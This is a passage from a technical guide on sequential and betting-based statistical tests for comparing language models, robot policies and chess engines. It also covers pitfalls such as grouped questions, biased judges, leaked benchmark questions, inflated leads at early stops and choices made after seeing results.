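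Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. Their procedure separated 76% of the pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. However, it could use up to twelve times as many questions, and they acknowledge that the fixed-sample method is more powerful for a given number of questions. They also did not correct for testing many pairs. The most important result for planning is that the savings depend on the gap between the models. Pairs more than two points apart usually needed at most 40% of the benchmark, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of it. Close pairs could stop early only if the evaluator agreed beforehand to treat models within two points of each other as equivalent.

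### Stakes that know the deadline

With the same number of results, betting is less likely than a fixed-size test to detect a real difference, partly because it leaves some of the error allowance unused. A cutoff of 20 keeps the false positive rate to at most 5% even in a run that never ends, so a gambler who stops after 100 results hasn't used all of the 5%. At a stake of 0.3, equal models produce a false positive in about 3.6% of runs by then. Betting also wastes any wealth that falls short of the cutoff, so a gambler who ends with 12 and never reached 20 can't declare a difference.

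Both losses shrink if the stakes take the deadline into account. With one question left and a wealth of 12, a stake of 0.3 can't reach 20, but a stake of two thirds does if B wins. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, recalculate the stake after every result from the growth still needed and the results still to come. For wins and losses at even odds, a simple version of the idea is

λ = √(2 log(20/W) / T)

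where W is current wealth and T is the number of results left. This is the stake that can reach 20 with the smallest further lead, using the approximation log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2. With 100 results to come and a wealth of 1, the stake is 0.24. If wealth is still 1 after 50 results, the stake rises to 0.35, and if it has reached 10, the stake falls to 0.17.

Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, work out when such departures from Kelly's rule pay off. They compare the growth needed per result, log(20/W)/T, with the growth rate that Kelly's stake provides:

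- If the two are close, or Kelly's stake is comfortably enough, a gambler who often strays from it does worse. They prove this for long runs.
- If the gambler is far behind, a bolder stake is better. Suppose B wins 60% of results, 20 are left and wealth is 1. Kelly's stake of 0.2 reaches 20 with a probability of 0.00086, and a stake of 0.75 with a probability of 0.13.
- If the gambler is ahead, a smaller stake can be safer. In their example, a success has a 99% chance where the null hypothesis says 20%, five results remain and wealth is 0.37. At Kelly's stake, one failure costs nearly everything, so the gambler needs three successes in a row, which has a 97.0% chance. At three quarters of that stake, the gambler can afford one failure and succeeds 99.9% of the time.

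The boundaries between these cases depend on the true distribution of results, which the gambler doesn't know. Taga and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 500,000 simulated runs to choose between half of Kelly's estimated stake, all of it, and the largest stake permitted. The error guarantee holds even if the network chooses badly, because it sets each stake before the result is observed. On six sets of real measurements of DNA and humidity, with 100 observations per run, the network had the highest chance of rejecting by the deadline in five cases and nearly the highest in the sixth. The experiments compared it with other betting methods, so they show how to reduce the power lost relative to the fixed-sample test but don't measure how much loss remains.

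### Turning a fixed-sample test into a bet

Koning and van Meer recover all of it. They start with the fixed-sample test and, after each result, calculate the probability that it will end in a rejection if the null hypothesis is true. In the example, the test rejects if B wins at least 42 of 69 discordant questions, which a fair coin would do 4.6% of the time. If B has won 28 of the first 40, it needs at least 14 of the remaining 29, which a fair coin would do 64% of the time.

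This running probability behaves like a gambler's wealth at fair odds, because its expected value after the next coin toss equals its current value. Dividing it by its starting value of 4.6% gives a wealth of 1 at the beginning, 14 after question 40, and either 22 or 0 at question 69. This wealth is the value of the earlier all-or-nothing bet, updated after every result, and the evaluator may reject as soon as it reaches 20.

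The test keeps the fixed sample's 80% power, but it usually has to run almost to the end. If B wins 65% of the time, the test rejects in about half of runs by question 60. With the steady stake of 0.3, it rejects in about half of runs by question 53, but in only about 65% by question 69.

Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, show that this trade-off is unavoidable. When both hypotheses specify the full distribution of results, no valid sequential test is more likely to reject by a deadline than the best fixed-sample test, tracked in this way. With bell-curve data, the optimal version never rejects before the last observation, because a sufficiently extreme final result could still outweigh any earlier evidence. An evaluator who is willing to wait until the deadline can therefore have anytime validity without reducing the chance of rejecting.

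An evaluator who wants to stop sooner can accept a slightly higher false positive rate. Koning and van Meer point to a 1982 rule by Gordon Lan and colleagues that rejects once the running probability passes some level γ. This raises the false positive rate to at most α/γ, so an evaluator who starts with a 4% test and stops at a probability of 80% keeps the rate within 5%.

An evaluator can also use the running probability to change the plan. Suppose B has won 36 of the first 60 questions and needs six of the last nine, which would happen 25% of the time with a fair coin. The evaluator can cancel those nine questions and run a new fixed-sample test on 100 fresh discordant questions at a significance level of 25%, which B passes with at least 54 wins. The overall false positive rate is still below 5%. The change has to come before the original test ends, because the probability is 0 or 1 once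 it ends, and a test at a level of 0 can never reject.

The construction needs the exact probabilities of future results under the null hypothesis. These are known for discordant questions, which the null hypothesis treats as coin tosses, and Koning and van Meer also derive versions for the z-test and t-test. With partial credit, the null hypothesis specifies only that B's average score is no higher than A's. This doesn't determine the full distribution of scores, so the probabilities can't be calculated and the evaluator has to return to ordinary bets or use a bell-curve approximation.

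Clerico and colleagues suggest another way to weigh speed against power: giving a rejection a value that declines with time. If the value after n questions is proportional to e^(−n/T), a good constant bet is bolder than Kelly's. With a win share of 65% and T = 50, a verdict after 50 questions is worth 37% of an immediate one, and the formula gives a stake of 0.42 instead of 0.30. When T is below about 22 in this example, the recommended stake is so large that some runs never reject. Clerico and colleagues also cap stakes near the cutoff, since wealth above 20 has no use. At a wealth of 18, a stake of 0.11 is enough to reach 20, and if B loses, the gambler keeps 16 instead of the 12.6 left by a stake of 0.3.

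### Comparing robots with a few dozen trials

Robot researchers have good reason to limit trials, because a person usually has to reset the scene after each one. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compare policies, the trained programs that control a robot, by how often each succeeds at a task. Their test, STEP, requires a maximum number of trials. For each number of trials up to that maximum, a computer works out which pairs of success counts should lead to a rejection. It includes as many pairs as possible while spreading the 5% error allowance evenly over the trials.

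The table compares STEP with a test based on e-values that has no maximum number of trials, and with an idealised version of Wald's test that was given the true success rates. It shows how many trials per policy each test needed to reach a verdict. The limit on false positives was 5% for the real robots and 1% for the simulated ones.

| Task | Success rates | Maximum | STEP | E-value test | Idealised test |
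|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 | 33 | 26 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 | 192 | 128 |
| Stack cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 | 329 | 135 |

The e-value test was as quick as STEP when the gap between the policies was large, and about 45% slower on the two hardest tasks. Over the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy and the e-value test needed 554. STEP's reported saving of up to 32% is relative to a third method, which needed 578 trials and relies on a large-sample approximation.

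Setting a generous maximum number of trials delayed STEP's verdict only slightly. On the spill task, raising the maximum from 50 to 200 moved the verdict from trial 8 to trial 9, and raising it to 500 moved the verdict to trial 13. The researchers also ran a standard fixed-sample test after every trial, and its error rate exceeded the set limit.

No method reached a decision on the close comparisons. For example, two policies that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting a gap of this size takes around 500 trials per policy, but 10 to 60 are typical in the field.

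### How chess engines accept changes

Developers of chess engines, by contrast, can easily generate more games, but most changes to a strong engine make only a tiny difference. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, test each proposed change on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that play the new version against the current one. According to the Stockfish documentation, the server publishes running results and stops a test once the result is statistically significant.

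The stopping rule comes from Wald. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the server runs a generalised sequential probability ratio test, which replaces unknown quantities, such as the share of drawn games, with the values that best fit the results so far. The stated error rates are approximate and become exact only as they approach zero. The developers set two Elo bounds, one for a change that isn't worth having and one for a change that is, and the test ends when the evidence clearly favours one of them. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* says that contributors test each change in fast games and then in slower ones. If each stage lets through 5% of useless changes, only 0.25% pass both.

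Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives typical settings for a developer's own tests, with bounds of 0 and 5 Elo points and error rates of 5% each way. A five-point lead means an expected score of 50.7% per game. If half the games are draws, a fixed-sample test with these error rates needs about 26,000 games. The sequential test needs about 13,000 on average when the true difference is at either bound. When the difference is halfway between the bounds, the average is about 21,000, and the test is equally likely to accept or reject the change.

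Wald's lower limit matters here because most proposed changes don't help, and in a betting test without such a limit, the developers would keep playing games on each of them until they gave up. In return for stopping sooner, they accept that a change worth two or three points will often fail.

### Choosing a test

The best choice depends first on what each question costs. In the example with 20% of questions discordant, Pocock's five checks save about 70 questions on average, 14 of them discordant. This saves $350 if each question is an agent task costing $5, and seven cents if each costs a tenth of a cent.

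Running questions in parallel further reduces the benefit of stopping early. Ling and colleagues note that testing in stages can take longer overall, even when it uses fewer questions. If a team can run a whole benchmark at once in ten minutes, and each of five stages also takes ten minutes, testing in stages is slower unless the test stops after the first. Large batches are a reasonable compromise. A betting test can place its bets on a finished batch in the order drawn beforehand, and if it stops partway through, the evaluator wastes at most the rest of that batch.

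| Situation | Test to prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions are cheap and the whole benchmark runs in parallel | Fixed sample, using every question | It has the most power, and stopping early saves almost nothing |
| Questions are expensive, results arrive in stages and the budget is firm | Group sequential test with three to five checks | It is cheaper on average and needs only a slightly larger maximum |
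| Only a few dozen pass-or-fail trials are possible | An exact sequential test with a set maximum, such as STEP | It uses nearly all of the error allowance without a bell-curve approximation |
| Data are cheap and unlimited, and many candidates are probably no better | Wald's test with two bounds | It also stops quickly on candidates that don't help |
| There is no planned end, or someone may want to add questions later | Betting test | Its guarantee doesn't depend on a maximum |
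| The models are probably far apart | Betting test or any other sequential test | All of them stop early, so the choice matters little |
| The models are close and the claim is about one benchmark | Betting test for a finite benchmark, in random order | The evidence grows quickly as the remaining questions run out |
| The models are close and the claim is about new questions | Fixed sample, as large as the budget allows | Early stopping is unlikely, so power matters most |

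## What can a valid betting test still get wrong?

A betting test limits false positives only for the claim it bets against, and only if every bet is fair when the evaluator places it. Evaluators can make a bet unfair without noticing, for example by treating related questions as separate bets. Even if every bet is fair, they can be wrong about the models because the scores measure something other than quality or the lead they report is larger than the real one.

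### Questions that come in groups

Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and multilingual benchmarks ask the same question in many languages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get most of the questions about it wrong. So if B wins the first question about a passage, it is more likely than A to win the next one, even if the models are equally accurate overall. An even-odds bet on B for that next question then has an expected profit, which breaks the test's guarantee.

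In an extreme case, each question appears in ten languages, and whichever model wins it in one language wins it in all ten. Suppose the models are equally accurate and the gambler stakes 0.3 on every translation. Each question multiplies wealth by 1.3¹⁰ = 13.8 if B wins it and by 0.7¹⁰ = 0.03 if A does. Wealth passes 20 if B wins the first two questions, and the false positive rate is about 60% instead of 5%.

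Real questions are less closely linked. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) used Anthropic's models to measure how much the grouping increases the standard error of a model's average score. The last column is calculated from the square of Miller's ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error with grouping ÷ without | Equivalent number of unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
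| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (translated mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

Survey statisticians describe this loss with Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. On MGSM, n is 10 and the design effect is 1.88² ≈ 3.5, so ρ is about 0.28. A comparison of two models depends on the correlation between their score differences within a group, which may not be 0.28. If it were, the six-point lead that took 330 unrelated questions to establish would take nearly 1,200 translated ones.

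The remedy is to place one bet per group, or block. The evaluator adds up the score differences in a block, divides by the size of the largest block to keep the result between −1 and 1, and bets on that number. Dividing every block by the same number gives each question equal weight. If two blocks might be related, for example because their questions come from the same template, the evaluator should merge them.

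Block bets have an advantage when there are few blocks. Ordinary methods estimate the correlation from the data, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, tests set to a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that the standard intervals fail for grouped questions in small evaluations. A block bet doesn't estimate the correlation, so its 5% limit holds for any number of blocks, although at even odds it needs at least five to reach the threshold of 20.

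*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) used block bets to test whether vision-language models can read candlestick charts, which show how a price moved in each period. Each test item is a pair of charts that differ in only one detail, such as whether the price really broke out of its earlier range. The model scores 1 if its forecast changes in the direction that chart-reading rules imply, ½ if it doesn't change and 0 if it changes in the other direction. A model that ignores the detail should average ½, so the bounded-mean bet from earlier applies, with m = ½.

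Charts of the same asset from the same dates are related, so the valid test groups them into episodes and bets on each episode's average score. Wang also publishes a replay that bets pair by pair, but only as a descriptive aid for budgeting. The main results come from fixed-sample methods that also resample whole episodes. None of the seven models scored materially above ½. Open models gave both charts exactly the same probability in 86% to 96% of pairs, while commercial models changed their probability more often, but usually in the wrong direction.

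Wang warns that shuffling the pairs doesn't make them separate bets, because an episode's earlier pairs still give information about its later ones, even when they are spread through the run. The finite-benchmark bet described earlier is an exception. It remains fair without blocks because only the order is random.

Several answers to the same question also form a block. Averaging them before betting helps up to a point. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of a model's score by a third. Averaging six reduces it by five ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

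### Scores from a biased judge

Suppose people like A's and B's answers equally, but a language-model judge prefers B's style and picks B on 55% of prompts. With the ideal stake, wealth reaches 20 after about 600 prompts. The test correctly rejects the claim that the judge doesn't favour B, but the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that B's answers are better. More prompts would only make the evidence for that conclusion look stronger.

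Evaluators can correct the judge with a small number of human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many cheap predictions with a few true values and still get valid intervals. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, extended the idea to betting. Let e(d) = 1 + λd be the usual betting factor. The evaluator sends each answer pair to a person with a probability π, fixed before the draw, and multiplies wealth by

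e(judge) + (e(person) − e(judge)) × ξ/π

where ξ is 1 if a person labels the pair and 0 if not. On average, the second term replaces the judge's verdict with the person's, so the bet is fair whenever a bet on human verdicts would be. It is the same correction that Wu and colleagues applied to predicted answers.

With a stake of 0.05 and a 10% chance of a human label, a verdict for B from the judge multiplies wealth by:

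- 1.05 if nobody checks it or if the person agrees
- 0.55 if the person sees a tie
- 0.05 if the person prefers A

Suppose the judge always prefers B, while people are evenly split. Without human labels, the gambler's wealth would reach 20 after 62 prompts. With the correction from human labels, the expected factor is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, so the gambler expects no profit.

Each wrong verdict causes a heavy loss, so the stake λ can be at most π/(2 − π) to keep wealth from going negative. That limit is 0.053 when people label 10% of the pairs. How many labels the judge saves also depends on its accuracy. Suppose people prefer B on 65% of prompts and the judge agrees with them 90% of the time, whichever model they prefer. With a stake of 0.04, wealth reaches 20 after about 390 prompts and 39 human labels, compared with 66 labels using people alone. If the judge agrees 80% of the time,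 even the best stake requires about 59 labels, so the judge saves few labels.

Csillag and colleagues tested the method on health surveys and satellite data, not on language-model judges. They first estimated how common diabetes was from survey answers, with true diagnoses for only 1% of people. The uncorrected predictions gave a narrow interval that missed the true rate. The corrected interval contained the true rate and was narrower than one based on the diagnoses alone. They then monitored a classifier of forest types whose error rate rose gradually, with true labels for 0.5% of cases. Using the uncorrected predictions triggered an alarm before the error rate passed its limit. The corrected bet detected the problem much sooner than a bet on the labelled cases alone.

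As with adaptively chosen questions, the evaluator has to pick the pairs for labelling at random, not just check the verdicts that look suspicious. The method also can't correct the human graders' biases. If the graders prefer longer answers, the corrected bet will also favour them. Ling and colleagues add that this kind of method often reduces the number of human reviews but not the number of model runs, and that the cost should include the judge's calls.

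### Questions used before the test

If developers have used the benchmark questions to improve a model, its results on those questions are partly known before the evaluator bets, so the bets are no longer fair.

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 70% and make unrelated errors. On 500 questions, measured accuracy varies by about two points from luck alone, so the best of the 20 will score about 3.8 points too high on average. Rerunning the winning prompt on the same questions would largely reproduce its luck. *Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses the same bias when someone picks the better of two options. With two prompts in this example, the bias would be about 1.2 points.

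*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. Two automatic tuners, random search and DSPy, searched for better prompts at four budgets and produced a shortlist each time. The evaluators then scored the shortlist on separate questions. The table compares two ways of reporting the winning prompt's score, in points above a common reference, averaged over the 44 combinations of model and budget.

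| Tuner and subject | Same questions choose and score the winner | One half chooses, the other half scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, mathematics | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| DSPy, mathematics | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Random search, law | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| DSPy, law | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Zhang and colleagues present the first column as evidence of a "winner's curse", but it overstates the effect. They compare against the expected score of a rule that picks a prompt from the shortlist at random, with slightly higher chances for better prompts. A prompt with 35% accuracy is only 1.05 times as likely to be picked as one with 30%, so this expected score is close to the shortlist's average. Some of the gap is therefore a real gain from choosing a good prompt, as they acknowledge. The last column is a better measure of the bias from reusing questions. It may still be slightly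 too high, because half the questions identify the best prompt less reliably than all of them.

A bias of 0.7 to 0.9 points matters when neighbouring models on a leaderboard are less than two points apart. A betting test avoids this bias if the testers finish tuning, freeze both models and their prompts, and then bet only on questions that nobody used in tuning. The tuning results can still help the gambler choose the stake.

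Questions can also leak into a model's training data. Suppose both models would answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly without leakage, but 50 of the questions were in B's training data and B gets all of those right. A gets 30 of the 50 right, so B leads by two points on the full benchmark. If 20% of questions are discordant, the finite-benchmark bet would confirm this lead after about 750 questions. The result would be correct for that benchmark, but the lead would disappear on new questions.

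No choice of stake can correct for leaked questions, so the evaluator has to prevent the leak. They can write new questions after both models' training data ends, keep the questions private, or ask for forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Wang's charts hide company names, dates and absolute prices, and the benchmark sets the outcomes itself rather than taking them from the market, so remembering the real prices wouldn't help a model.

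### Leads that look too large at the stop

An evaluator who stops when wealth reaches 20 is more likely to stop during a lucky run, so early stops exaggerate the lead. Suppose again that 20% of questions are discordant, B wins 65% of those, and B's true lead is six points. With a constant stake of 0.3, wealth is always close to 20 at the stop, so the length of the run almost completely determines the observed lead:

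| B's wins and losses at the stop | Questions asked, roughly | Observed lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 60 | 20 points |
| 17 and 4 | 105 | 12 points |
| 35 and 17 | 260 | 7 points |
| 62 and 37 | 500 | 5 points |
| 121 and 80 | 1,000 | 4 points |

About half of the runs stop by the third row, with an observed lead of about seven points or more. Runs that take much longer understate the lead. Tests that end without a rejection also give estimates that are too low on average. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) confirmed this in 100,000 simulated runs.

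Fixed-sample tests also exaggerate effects if people look only at the significant results. In the earlier example with 69 discordant questions, B needs 42 wins, and the runs that reach 42 have an average win share of 67% instead of 65%. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (2026) reports that clinical trials stopped early for success can overstate the benefit substantially, but usually not by much more than similar positive trials of fixed size. The overstatement is larger when a trial crosses a strict early threshold, according to work cited in *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022).

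Statisticians can correct the estimate, as Ho and Thomas (2026) do in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* for online experiments at the software company Atlassian, using a version of Wald's test. They simulate the whole stopping rule for many possible effect sizes and report the size at which a result at least as favourable would occur half the time. When the true effect was an increase of 10% and small batches of data arrived each day, the uncorrected estimate was typically 1.4 percentage points too high, and the corrected one was almost exactly right. With the largest batches, though, the correction turned an overestimate of 1.1 points into an underestimate of 1.2.

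*Let Them Peek* (2026) suggests another correction, which uses a sceptical prior to shrink the estimate toward zero. Corrected estimates can also be confusing. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* notes that they may show no benefit even though the trial stopped because of a benefit.

A simpler option is to report the confidence sequence, which is still valid when you stop. After 35 wins and 17 losses, the sequence described earlier puts B's win share between 46% and 85%. That range includes 50%, even though the gambler has just rejected 50%, because the gambler started with the ideal stake, while the sequence's stake has to be estimated from the results.

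Evaluators who care mainly about the size of the lead can stop when the interval is narrow enough, whichever model is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* replayed language-model evaluations with this kind of rule and found that scores computed from the questions asked before the stop were biased by at most 0.007, even when the rule stopped after 20% of the questions. An evaluator who stops because one model is ahead can ask new questions after the decision and estimate the lead from those alone.

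### Choices made after seeing the results

The guarantee fails if the evaluator chooses the stake, the score or the models after seeing the results. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models on accuracy, a judge's rating, cost and speed, and then reports whichever test reached 20. The false positive rate can be as high as 20%. Someone who looks at the standings of 20 models and then tests only the most promising pair needs the same higher cutoff as someone who tests every pair. The software library *evalci* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing every pair of models and correcting for all the comparisons, whether or not the user reports them.

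An evaluator can follow whichever candidate currently leads if the test accounts for the advantage this gives the leader. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) does this for medical trials that compare several doses with a placebo. When each patient either responds or doesn't, the leading dose gains an unfair advantage only when several doses are tied for the lead, because the next result then decides which one the analyst counts as the leader. The method calculates this advantage and adjusts the evidence for it.

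Publishing only successful tests misleads readers even if every test is valid. Suppose developers test 100 useless changes and 10 useful ones, using tests with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. They announce about five useless changes and eight useful ones, so nearly 40% of the announcements are false. Readers can't correct for this unless they know about the other 97 tests. Ho and Thomas warn that their correction for early stopping doesn't remove the bias from selective reporting.

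Evaluators can prevent most of these problems by registering their choices publicly before the first result. A registration for one comparison might look like this:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, prompts and sampling settings of A and B |
| Null hypothesis | B is no more accurate than A on average on new questions from the same source |
| Questions | 2,000 questions written after both models' training data ended, in an order drawn from a published random seed |
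| Blocks | All questions about the same passage form one block |
| Score | Right or wrong by a reference answer, with timeouts and unreadable answers counted as wrong |
| Judge, if there is one | Its version and instructions, with 10% of answers, chosen at random, sent to people |
| Bet | Money split equally among stakes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with a cutoff of 20 |
| Other comparisons | None, or a list of all those that share the 5% error rate |
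| Report | The confidence sequence at the stop, and a log of every run started, including abandoned ones |

It is easy to forget to register a rule for unreadable answers, but an evaluator who decides after the run to drop A's timeouts and count B's can change the winner. If the users' mix of tasks matters, it belongs in the registration too, because keeping the option to change it later requires the much slower stratified design that Hait describes.

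The evaluator doesn't have to register a sample size or a stopping time. But if the stake changes during the run, readers need a log of when the evaluator set each stake to tell whether it came before its result. Ling and colleagues also say that others need complete logs to reproduce an evaluation that runs in stages.
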